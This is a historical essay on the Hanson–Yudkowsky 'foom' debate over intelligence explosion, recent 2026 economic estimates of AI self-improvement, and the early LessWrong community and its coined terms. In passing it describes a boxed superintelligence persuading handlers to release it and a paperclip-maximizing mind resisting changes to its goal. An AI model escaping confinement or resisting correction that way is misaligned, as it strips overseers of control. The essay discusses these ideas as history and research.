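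Hanson had objected in 1998 that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky answered this kind of worry by pointing to human evolution. Selection pressure on the ancestors of humans had been roughly constant, and equal steps in intelligence had not taken exponentially longer. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence always gets steeply harder to improve, but it covers only the stretch from apes to people. Because it comes from a process that changed genes, it can't show how hard further improvement would be for a machine that rewrites its own code.

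### An illustration with numbers

A small model puts numbers on Yudkowsky's equation of 1998, in which the rate of improvement, y′, depends on ability, y. It is only an illustration, and neither man used these figures. A research system starts with an ability of 1 and at first improves by 0.1 a year. There are three possible rules for what happens next:

- **Constant rate.** Outsiders do all the improving, so y′ = 0.1 and y = 1 + 0.1t.
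- **In proportion to ability.** A system twice as able improves twice as fast, so y′ = 0.1y and y = e^(0.1t).
- **In proportion to the square of ability.** A system twice as able improves four times as fast, so y′ = 0.1y² and y = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t).

| Years | Constant rate | In proportion to ability | In proportion to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
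| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.4 | No value |

After five years, an observer with a rough measure of ability would struggle to tell the three apart. Under the third rule, the first tenfold gain takes nine years, the second takes eleven months and the third takes 33 days. The formula reaches infinity at year ten, so something missing from the model, such as the supply of hardware, would have to stop the process earlier.

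Yudkowsky suggested that the curves would have to fall in a "narrow range" to permit a smooth, soft takeoff. If ability y improves at a rate proportional to a power of y, steady exponential growth requires a power of exactly 1. But after twenty years, y reaches about 9 with a power of 1.1 and about 6 with a power of 0.9, and people living through either would call it gradual. With the power of 1.1, y goes to infinity only after a century. Feedback slightly above the critical strength is therefore not enough for a takeoff within weeks, and a believer in foom has to argue that it would be well above.

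The model also follows a single system, so it leaves out Hanson's point about improvements leaking to competitors. If every competitor promptly copies each improvement, they all advance together and none takes over, however fast they advance.

### Past trends or causes

At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his view ought to produce numbers. He explained why in "The Weak Inside View". Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they could predict each part of it precisely. For a familiar kind of project, people do better to take the "outside view" and ask how long similar projects took. Yudkowsky thought neither method works for something truly new, and that the best anyone can do is picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the support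 strongly favors one side.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, which human engineers had kept going with brains that always ran at the same speed. If better-designed minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, he expected progress to speed up, though he would not say by how much. This is persuasive for the part of the work that consists of thinking, but Max More had pointed out in 1998 that even a very fast mind has to run experiments and wait for the results.

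Hanson preferred to talk about abstractions, meaning choices about which details to ignore. For example, someone judging how hard a hammer is to carry considers its weight and volume but can ignore its texture and colour, which matter if it is a wall decoration. He relied on the abstractions that economists use to study growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed his own and few others had tried them. Yudkowsky answered that a thin ten-foot pin has very little volume but is extremely annoying to carry. He argued that people know which features matter because they imagine carrying the object, so they need a causal picture before they can choose an abstraction.

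His second example was the death of Socrates. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other humans, or because they know what the poison does to the junction between nerves and muscles, even if they have never seen a person drink it. The second method can handle new cases. But it works for hemlock because chemists have studied many molecules, and in 2008 nobody had studied a self-improving AI.

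Hanson had already tried to test the theory in June. If changes to the optimizing process matter most, the largest accelerations should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found a poor match. By one count the fossil record shows five dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, and perhaps two of the five were on Yudkowsky's list. The jumps to farming and to industry were about as large as the jump to humans. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help much with farming.

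Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into what he had said and that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf might burn 10 percent more energy and hunt 20 percent better. It would replace the old kind, but the land would support fewer wolves because each one needed more food. He was right that a better design can make a population shrink, but this also means that the historical record can give his theory little support. Hanson told him he hoped there was some other data behind it. Yudkowsky replied that he needed far less precision than an economist because he was asking only obvious questions, including whether a soft takeoff was possible, though Hanson plainly did not find the answer to that one obvious.

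Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he used the name "reference class tennis" for arguments over which past cases to compare the Singularity with. One critic had grouped it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true, and so dismissed it. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry and predicted another jump in growth. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair, but people who reason from causes have much the same freedom in choosing which causes to include.

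### Concessions and the 2013 book

Hanson and Yudkowsky both believed that honest reasoners who take each other's opinions seriously should not agree to disagree. Yudkowsky mentioned this in the middle of the debate, while he and Hanson still disagreed.

Both men conceded some points but kept their main positions. Hanson accepted that past trends suggest the future "but not strongly so", and that deep insights can be more powerful than fitting trends. Yudkowsky admitted that comparing an AI to a graph of Earth's history folded in on itself was still an analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. He also said he might have to discard his theory if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data. Nobody had measured how much one gain in ability contributes to the next.

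They also disagreed about how to hold a debate. On 21 November Hanson complained that they could not get much further until Yudkowsky made his key argument directly. Yudkowsky wanted to go through the subject in order and settle each disagreement as it came up, because he worried that people who start from the conclusion tend to rationalise. This approach had suited his daily essays, but it frustrated Hanson, who wanted an argument he could answer. Hanson titled one of his last posts in the series "What Core Argument?"

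The two debated again, in person, in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Dai's wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala in spring 2012 to write a summary and analysis of the whole exchange. Sotala had a draft that November. In 2013 the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the collected posts as a book with the same title as Dai's page. It included Sotala's final version, a transcript of the 2011 debate and a new technical report by Yudkowsky.

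The summary takes up nearly sixty pages, much less than the 55 posts. It gave readers the argument about speed in one place, three years after Goertzel had complained that nobody would do this for the argument as a whole. Yudkowsky's report of about 150 pages, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", discusses the returns to larger brains, faster thought and bigger populations. It puts the question in terms closer to Hanson's than Yudkowsky's 2008 posts did.

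The book is convenient but not an exact record. Hanson and Yudkowsky mention minor updates and corrections, some of which affect the wording. Yudkowsky's post of June 2008 appears as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", though its web address still contains "singularity". Hanson's "AI Go Foom" is dated 10 November but quotes a post of 18 November.

### The question in 2026

Companies now build AI by training models with enormous amounts of data and computing power, not by coding intelligence by hand or copying it from a brain, the two routes on Hanson's list. They also use the models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from taking short snippets of code from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Researchers can therefore try to measure the feedback that Hanson and Yudkowsky could only imagine. World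 Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* treats the outcome as depending on whether that feedback is stronger than diminishing returns.

The most thorough attempt is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, dated 15 September 2026. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, that METR wants to know whether to expect an acceleration because it needs to forecast AI capabilities.

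Their basic measure is an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of further improvement rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and outside inputs such as human labour are held fixed. If it is below 1, growth slows. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 it keeps accelerating by itself. In the illustration above, the elasticity is the power of y, which was 0 for the first rule, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found it to be well below 1, as Hanson's remark about easy improvements would suggest.

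AI research has a second loop, because better algorithms produce better models and better models help people find better algorithms. To see whether this tips the balance, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research is about 1, since the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year.
2. The response of capabilities to better algorithms is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
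3. The response of research effort to better capabilities is almost unknown.

The product exceeds 1 if the third quantity is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would have required a gain of about ninefold.

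So the loop does not yet appear to sustain itself, and the authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the return was probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

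Those figures measure how much help the researchers use, which can grow much faster than what they discover. If research inputs grow faster than algorithms improve, the first of the three quantities falls below 1 and the threshold rises.

Bottlenecks are the best argument against a runaway process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.01, slightly less than half, and further progress on the same step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which stall unless AI also speeds up the limiting step. Hanson had made a similar point in IEEE Spectrum about improving one part of a complex device. Experiments may be one such bottleneck, because even faster minds would have to wait for the chips that run them. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing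 power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

AI improves most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so those abilities might improve quickly while most of the economy changes slowly. Neither man quite predicted this. Hanson projected faster growth across the whole economy, and Yudkowsky expected a machine that was good at achieving any goal it chose.

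Forecasters also disagree, partly because they answer different questions. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and a group of superforecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic said there was a 60 percent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Low odds of faster growth and high odds of such an AI could both be right, because progress at a fully automated laboratory need not accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

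There is less evidence on whether one project would pull away from the rest. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerates rapidly, small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations at once and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. In that case, the leaks Hanson described would keep competitors closer together but speed them all up, leaving everyone less time to correct a mistake.

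In October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) pointed out that self-improvement can happen through a combination of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, without any one program rewriting its own code. The paper treats AI systems doing most of the work with limited human direction as a separate and stronger possibility, which it calls uncertain because current systems still have trouble with long and complex tasks.

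## The opening of LessWrong in 2009: open posting, voting and a temporary ban on AI talk

On 17 November 2008, while Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about foom, Overcoming Bias carried a post titled "Whither OB?", on what should become of the blog itself. Somebody registered the name lesswrong.com three weeks later. Timelines Wiki gives the dates:

- 10 December 2008: registration of the domain
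- 27 January 2009: Yudkowsky's status report on the plan
- 26 February: test version, with posting by administrators only
- 5 March: posting open to other users
- 12 March: the LessWrong wiki
- 16 April: a live chat channel in existence by this date

The site that opened in March was rather different from the one Yudkowsky had described in January. Under his January plan, all posts would appear first on the new site, where readers would vote on them. The chief editors would then promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would become the front page for the whole project. He thought one or two weeks of work remained, but it took about a month. If readers didn't supply good posts, he, Hanson and Bostrom might split Overcoming Bias off again. A commenter under the announcement, evidently Hanson, was more guarded, writing that Yudkowsky was developing a new website and would tentatively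 promote some of its posts, for as long as their quality and relevance justified it.

The three editors revised the plan before the test version went live, and the two sites ended up separate. Each showed the other's five latest posts in a sidebar. In the announcement on Overcoming Bias on 5 March 2009, Yudkowsky told readers not to expect regular summaries of LessWrong there.

Different aims are a more likely reason than a quarrel. Yudkowsky was trying to start a community, while Hanson had a blog that he liked. In that first week of March, Hanson's blog covered Barack Obama's economic policy, the weak evidence behind guidelines for heart patients, and a pizza maker that listed sugar as "evaporated cane juice". There is no sign of a quarrel, and Hanson had administrator's powers on LessWrong. He also wrote two of its first posts, one on how people might test their own rationality and another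 on the disadvantages of being rational.

Some readers doubted that the new format would help. One pointed out that hardly anyone except Hanson and Yudkowsky was submitting posts at the time, and argued that anyone committed enough to write good posts regularly would rather start their own blog. GreaterWrong, another site for browsing LessWrong's archive, lists fifty posts from 22 January to 4 March 2009. Yudkowsky wrote 47 of them, Hanson wrote two, and the other is a technical test. These figures give the reader's argument only limited support, because nobody else could post until 5 March and most of the fifty were written for the old blog.

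LessWrong ran on software adapted from the open-source code of Reddit, a site where users share links and vote on them. The company Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) credited LessWrong to the Future of Humanity Institute and repeated Overcoming Bias's disclaimer about Oxford's opinions. He did not say what the site cost or who paid for it, and he did not mention the Singularity Institute, where he worked.

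Yudkowsky also moved his old essays from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong. On his own website he called them "seed content", and he had the old web addresses forward to the new ones so that links between the essays kept working. LessWrong's archive is therefore older than the site. LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2009 Articles Summaries* covers his January 2009 essays on what a future worth living in would be like, which he wrote a month before LessWrong opened to visitors. The move also meant that newcomers found several hundred essays by him and little by anyone else.

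### Votes and karma

Anyone could open an account and comment. Publishing a post required 20 points of "karma", which on 5 March meant 20 upvotes on one's comments, though an administrator could temporarily exempt someone. Hanson had chosen the contributors to Overcoming Bias, but readers' votes determined who could post on LessWrong.

The surviving version of *About Less Wrong* includes later changes, such as a separate discussion area with a threshold of 2 points, but it shows how the system worked once it had settled:

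| Rule | What it did |
|---|---|
| A vote on a comment moves its writer's karma by 1 point | Rewarded frequent, well-liked commenters |
| A vote on a main post moves it by 10 | Made a post with a score of 5 worth as much as fifty comments with a score of 1 |
| Comments at −3 or lower collapse | Let three more downvotes than upvotes hide a comment from most readers |
| A user can cast downvotes up to four times their karma | Kept people who had contributed nothing from voting others down |
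| Editors promote posts to the front page | Gave casual visitors a filtered selection |

The editors were to consider popularity, but also new content, clear argument, good writing and importance. Comments were threaded, with each reply under the comment it answered, so two people could pursue a side issue without burying everyone else's conversation. On Overcoming Bias, comments had run in a single column, split into pages of fifty.

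Before the opening, one reader asked how the site would avoid "the downward drag of democracy". Another worried that voting would reward biases the users shared. The sharpest exchange was between Yudkowsky and Caledonian, a persistent critic whose comments Yudkowsky had sometimes deleted. Yudkowsky said he looked forward to downvoting them instead. Caledonian replied that Yudkowsky had already half sealed himself inside a sphere of agreeable ideas and would now be able to seal himself in completely.

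Caledonian had a point, though readers can still open a collapsed comment, unlike a deleted one. The more serious problem was that most of the first voters had come from Overcoming Bias and had been reading Yudkowsky for months. They could hide his critics' comments by voting for what they found sensible, without intending to censor anyone. But when Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012, it became one of the highest-rated posts on the site.

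Yudkowsky was more afraid that people would downvote too little. In "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", posted on 21 April 2009, he argued that good online communities die because their decent members are too uneasy about censorship to keep out fools, who make the conversation worse and drive away the people worth talking to. He urged readers who hesitated to downvote to trust their own judgment. He had feared much the same for his Singularitarian list ten years earlier.

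The system quickly produced a lot of activity. In *Open Thread April 2009* (2009), a newcomer had assumed that the site was a year or two old because some users had more than 1,000 points. The newcomer was delighted to find that it was only a month or two old, and asked why it had broken away from Overcoming Bias. So by April LessWrong was attracting at least some people who had not followed the older blog closely. Another commenter suggested moving a long argument about dieting to the thread from elsewhere on the site.

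### The topics nobody could name

In an early version of its "About" page, LessWrong asked users not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) until the end of April 2009, to "prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established". According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, users began calling these "The Topics that Must Not be Named". The Singularity Institute became "The Institute that Must Not be Named", although the rule listed only the two topics.

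Yudkowsky had asked for the ban himself. He announced it on 9 February in *And Say No More Of It*, eleven days after his essay on the fragility of value. "Anything done with an ulterior motive has to be done with a pure heart", he wrote. He meant that someone who writes about rationality to recruit people to a cause must still write about it properly, for its own sake, and can't do that while constantly bringing up the cause. He thought he had recently brought up his own cause too much, and apologised to readers who had no interest in it.

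He also argued that a site meant for a general audience could shrink to a circle of AI enthusiasts before it was established. And he counted Friendly AI, like quantum mechanics and consciousness, among the subjects that make many people lose their judgment even when there is truth in them. That view is odd coming from Friendly AI's leading advocate, but it fits his experience on the email lists.

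He kept to the rule. In the weeks before 9 February he had been writing about value, utopia and a first meeting with aliens. After that date, his post titles were about cynicism, maturity and people who pretend to be wise.

Other users enforced the ban, and in one thread they stopped a sceptic who had listed several disagreements with Yudkowsky and others. The sceptic thought that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, might be possible, that AI was not yet a mature science and would have to become an empirical one, and that computer science was close to the worst training for it. Someone thanked the sceptic for speaking up, then said that "topics like these aren't supposed to be discussed until May". The sceptic knew the field well enough to have opinions about its methods, and was objecting to the unfriendly-AI claim's account of how AI would work. The ban therefore kept newcomers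 from seeing such objections as well as Yudkowsky's preaching.

It was not obvious what the ban covered. One user asked whether it included thought experiments about Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly, since Omega could well be a superintelligent machine. Anna Salamon, who worked with the Singularity Institute, suggested considering a sister site for AI and the Singularity that ran on the same software. Commenters there could be expected to have read LessWrong, but LessWrong commenters would not need to have read the sister site, so the community interested only in rationality could continue after May. Someone objected that people on LessWrong would still be unable to mention AI when it was the best example, and proposed labels that would let readers hide topics that bored them.

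The ban lapsed at the end of April, and LessWrong did not become another SL4. On a later post about Friendly AI, a member told its author that the site was about human rationality, that votes on such posts made this clear, and that LessWrong was the successor to Overcoming Bias and not to the SL4 list. The member did not mind AI coming up in discussion, as mathematics and physics did. Two months had apparently been long enough for some users to regard AI as a side interest of the site.

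### Recruiting

Yudkowsky was open about wanting recruits. His January announcement of the new site ended with a postscript about the Singularity Institute, where Michael Vassar was about to become president. Vassar was in the San Francisco Bay Area for a couple of days, and Yudkowsky invited anyone seriously interested in getting involved to contact him. Yudkowsky also said in the announcement that he had saved a last series of essays, on building communities of rationalists, to start LessWrong with.

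He posted these in March and April 2009, and some of them are about the failures of the email lists. In "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" (20 March) he compared two fund-raising appeals. One was at the synagogue of his childhood, where members called out their pledges from their seats. The other he had run himself for "a nonprofit organization that may not be named", writing it with care and sending it to several mailing lists. Almost at once people began to post their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the organisation's mission, and others suggested people it could ask for money instead. Meanwhile donations were arriving, some with warm notes, but none of the donors said on the lists that they had given.

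Anyone following the discussion would have thought that nobody supported the appeal. Yudkowsky blamed a culture in which people feel clever when they disagree and slightly foolish when they agree. He wanted them to keep criticising but to be just as willing to say in public that they agreed, because a group that can only disagree out loud will lose to less reasonable groups that can act together. The same reluctance may have shaped the old archives, so the people whom an argument persuaded may have left fewer traces there than the ones it annoyed.

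Nine days later, he discussed recruitment in "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", which described a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site. He wrote that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, depend on people who reason a little better than usual. The institute, which he did not name, was an extreme case, so he had set out to create rationalists first.

Most of those rationalists would go on to do something else, and he said that was fine, because no cause can capture all the value it creates. If atheists and drug reformers both taught their supporters how to face an uncomfortable fact, each would benefit from the other's work, and they could share the same introductory material. This required people to be able to stop talking about their own cause for a while, "even though it is the best cause ever". They also had to see other causes as adding to the supply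 of clear-headed supporters rather than competing for a fixed number of them.

This is a sound argument for cooperation, but the causes did not start on equal terms. Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder and main writer, worked for the Singularity Institute, and his essays filled the site's archive. If atheists or drug reformers sent their supporters there, those supporters would find several hundred of his essays, including the ones about AI. A later commenter on *And Say No More Of It* noticed that, although Yudkowsky had repeatedly said other causes would be welcome, the site had plenty of individuals with other interests but no organised cause besides the Singularity Institute. Another commenter asked in reply whether it was all right to plug Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia.

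Under the same post, a reader who thought "refining the art of human rationality" was a superb mission statement wanted everyone on the site to live up to it. Someone wrote there that the post was "why LessWrong needs to be separated from SIAI". A commenter elsewhere called LessWrong mainly a set of beliefs and arguments selected for their power to convince people that building friendly AI was supremely important. *LessWrong*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopaedia that covered the site from May 2010, says that the blog is based on Yudkowsky's ideas and that many members share his interest in AI, the Singularity and cryonics.

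The critics were right that the institute recruited through LessWrong. On 1 December 2009 Salamon posted a call there for visiting fellows. She wrote that fifteen LessWrong users had spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects to reduce existential risk with the institute's support, and that the institute would now take people year-round.

This is harder to call deceptive, because Yudkowsky had explained his motive on Overcoming Bias before LessWrong opened, and again on LessWrong within its first month. But newcomers, who most needed the explanation, were likely to start with the "About" page, where they would learn about an institute at Oxford but not the one in California. The ban on mentioning AI made the connection even harder to see during the site's first weeks.

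The funnel may have distorted some readers' judgment, since a writer who wants recruits has an incentive to teach whichever lessons make his conclusion look right. But the essays on probability and evidence can be checked without reference to AI. Hanson knew them as well as anybody and still thought a sudden takeover by one machine very unlikely, so skill in reasoning did not automatically lead people to agree with the institute. For evidence about readers with less knowledge and confidence than Hanson, there is at least one survey.

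### The survey of 2009

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, then writing as "Yvain", became a regular contributor soon after LessWrong opened, according to EA Forum's *LessWrong*. In the spring of 2009 he asked the site's users to fill in a questionnaire, and he published the results in May. *Survey Results* covers 166 people. He sorted written answers into categories by hand, analysed the figures with a statistics program and put the data online for others to check. He removed twelve people who wanted their answers kept private and shuffled the rest, so that nobody could match the first row to the first person who had commented "I took it". A reader then pointed out that the data still included a column of times, which could reveal the original order.

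The respondents were a narrow group. All but six said they were male. A woman who commented on the results said she had known she was in a minority but had not realised how tiny it was. Of the 158 respondents who stated their race, 148 were white. The median age was 25, and about four in five were atheists. Libertarians were the largest political group, with 62 of 138 usable answers, followed by liberals with 53. The mean self-reported IQ was about 146, which one commenter doubted, comparing the figures to the weights people on a bodybuilding forum say they can lift.

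Alexander published no figures on how people had found the site, but other answers indicate that most had moved over from Overcoming Bias and had been keen readers of it. Respondents had been in the "OB/LW community" for an average of 13.6 months, when LessWrong was less than three months old. The average respondent had read about half of Overcoming Bias, slightly more of it by Yudkowsky than by Hanson. In early February Yudkowsky had published *Three Worlds Collide*, a story in eight parts about humans and two alien species, and 102 of the 166 respondents had an opinion on which of its two endings was better.

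Their answers on the Singularity and on catastrophe were as follows:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Year of the Singularity | Median 2067 |
| Whose version of the Singularity? | Yudkowsky's 85, Hanson's 29 |
| Chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90 percent of people | Mean 73 percent, median 80 percent |

The mean guess for the year was 9,899 AD, which Alexander blamed on one person who had answered 100,000. That can't be the whole explanation if many people answered. Among a hundred answers near 2070, one of 100,000 would raise the mean by about a thousand years, but the reported mean is almost eight thousand years later than 2070. Either other people also gave very late years or the actual answer had another zero. The median is the better figure either way.

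A few months after the foom debate, 51 percent of respondents chose Yudkowsky's description of the Singularity. Almost three times as many chose his as chose Hanson's, but 52 respondents chose neither. The result doesn't show how many of them feared unfriendly AI, because a person can expect a sudden takeoff without thinking that it will go badly. The question on catastrophe doesn't show this either, because it covers every way in which nine-tenths of humanity might die before 2100, including war and disease. The median respondent gave humanity an 80 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, which leaves about a one in five chance for all the causes combined.

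The questionnaire evidently asked which existential risk was the most severe, because one commenter was puzzled that someone had answered "asteroid strike" yet gave humanity only a 70 percent chance of surviving the century. Alexander left the totals for this question out of his summary, along with a few other questions that he hadn't worked out how to analyse. Those totals would have measured the last step of the claim directly.

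Alexander did find that people who had been around longer and read more were more likely to believe in cryonics and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, unusual ideas that Overcoming Bias had argued for at length. He reported no such pattern for belief in God or aliens. This could mean that the essays changed people's minds, or equally that readers who found the ideas silly had left before the 2009 survey. Alexander warned that he had compared every pair of variables, a couple of hundred in all, so about ten would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

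The respondents also did not always act on their beliefs. On average they gave a person frozen today a 22 percent chance of being revived, which one commenter called enormous, but only three had signed up to be frozen. If people acted on their beliefs about AI at the same rate, the institute would need many readers for each recruit.

Nobody knows how many regular readers ignored the survey, so its figures can't be taken to represent all readers. People who answer a long survey about a website tend to care more about the site, and those who answered this one had probably read more of Yudkowsky than those who didn't. If anything, the survey probably overstates agreement with him.

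The results of a larger survey in 2011, with 1,090 respondents, did include totals for the question about risks. Only 16.5 percent picked unfriendly AI as the most worrying existential risk, although 38.5 percent had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. One reader thought this looked bad for the institute and wondered whether the subject was too hard or the institute had explained it poorly. Another replied that if 83.5 percent had picked AI, people would have taken it as proof of groupthink.

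## The words these venues coined or spread

The phrase "unfriendly AI" was about ten years old when the 2011 LessWrong survey used it. It is one of a small set of terms for arguing about AI that members of the lists and blogs either invented or picked up elsewhere.

The Extropians made a custom of inventing words and liked to record who had coined them. Some entries in *Lexicon of Terms*, a transhumanist glossary, include a name and a date. One is for a word that Yudkowsky took from the novel *Flowers for Algernon* in 1996 and applied to anyone whose mental enhancement has a drawback.

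In March 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he needed a better term than "stupid" for ideas that a superintelligence would never act on, because the word had made his message seem aggressive. He wondered whether "nonthinkable" would have the right connotations. That word did not catch on, and neither did much of the other slang, so *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* had to include a glossary for present-day readers.

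### Coinages and borrowings

A "first use" is only the oldest one that somebody has found. For years, none of the surviving Extropians messages appeared in Google because the site that held them blocked search engines. Wei Dai noticed this in 2012, in the comments under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about the danger, and made a copy that search engines could index. Most messages from before July 1996 are still missing.

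Two of the most important terms came from outside the lists. "Singularity" was Vinge's word. Bostrom defined the term "existential risk" in a 2002 article for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The lists and blogs then spread both terms.

Vinge also seems to have coined "hard takeoff". He wrote of soft and hard takeoffs in the 1998 debate that Hanson organised. The term eventually prevailed, but Yudkowsky was slow to adopt it, and in October 2000 he was still writing about "the very-rapid-transcendence scenario".

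Yudkowsky probably coined the term "seed AI." In a message of 29 March 1999, a subscriber quoted him as giving 2020 as the most realistic date for "a seed AI transcendence." He had argued with Hanson about such a program in September 1998, so the term is likely older than that message. Bostrom still used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

The word "foom" imitates the sound of something taking off. Yudkowsky wrote of "FOOMgoing AIs" on SL4 in May 2003, during his quarrel with Hibbard, though the word is usually associated with the 2008 debate. Hanson, who did not believe in foom, may have done the most to publicize the word. He called one of his 2008 posts "AI Go Foom" and, according to the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wrote another in 2014 called "I Still Don't Get Foom".

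The idea of an AI box goes back to Drexler and Vinge, who discussed confinement without using the name. The name came from Yudkowsky's role-playing games of 2002 and reached academic print within about a year. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it, and that there was "even some preliminary experimental evidence" for this. He cites Yudkowsky's web page on the games, where Yudkowsky calls the results only anecdotal.

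"Optimization process" combines two ordinary engineering words that anyone could have put together earlier, so when Yudkowsky first used the phrase matters less than how he used it in 2008.

These are the oldest dated uses in the surviving record. A question mark means there is a specific reason to suspect an older use.

| Term | Oldest dated use | Who and where | Meaning then | What became of it |
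|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | September 1998 | Vinge, in the debate on his work | A sudden passage to superhuman intelligence | Common on SL4 by 2003; title of a Yudkowsky essay in 2008 |
| Seed AI | 29 March 1999 (?) | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | An AI that improves its own design | Still in Bostrom's book of 2014 |
| Friendly AI | September 2000 (?) | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | An AI whose goals are good for people | Lost ground to "AI alignment" after 2014 |
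| Unfriendly AI | June 2001 (?) | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | An AI without such goals, hostile or not | An answer in the LessWrong survey of 2011 |
| AI box | July 2002 (?) | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | A sealed computer with a guard | Bostrom cited the games in 2003 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 11 March 2003 (?) | Yudkowsky, Extropians list; the example without the full phrase | A powerful machine with a worthless goal | The best-known example of the danger |
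| Foom | May 2003 | Yudkowsky, SL4 | A hard takeoff by one AI | In the title of the 2013 book of the debate |
| Optimization process | 15 February 2004 (?) | Yudkowsky, SL4 | Anything that steers towards a goal | A main term of his 2008 essays |

The ideas are often much older than their names. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits Good with identifying the need for human-friendly goals in 1959 and the possibility of "pointless" optimisation by a superintelligence in 1970. Versenyi argued in 1974 that people could make robots perfectly safe only if they knew exactly what they themselves wanted, including in situations that had not yet arisen. This argument makes up most of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes. The venues added short names, which let people refer to such arguments without repeating them.

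### The paperclip maximizer

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that hostile AIs disturbed him because he expected them to have no attractive human qualities and to be only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". The paperclips in this message stand for a future in which no worthy successor replaces humanity. He did not explain the paperclips or say how a machine would come to have that goal. In the same thread he mentioned AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, as an example of something superhumanly effective, hostile and without consciousness.

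Bostrom presented his 2003 paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July. He first uses paperclips to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how such a mind might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

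Bostrom's 1998 park-bench example left open how such a machine would come to be built. According to the second passage, people would build it by accident.

It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip example. Yudkowsky's message predates the conference by four and a half months, but authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI and on the box, but credited nobody for the paperclips. Either man could have heard the example from the other in conversation. Yudkowsky claimed it on a podcast in 2018 ("As far as I know, it's me"), and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message he remembered writing. Nobody has publicly produced it. Yudkowsky's mention of paperclips is the older of the two by date, although Bostrom had already expressed a version of the underlying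 idea.

#### Two ways to get paperclips

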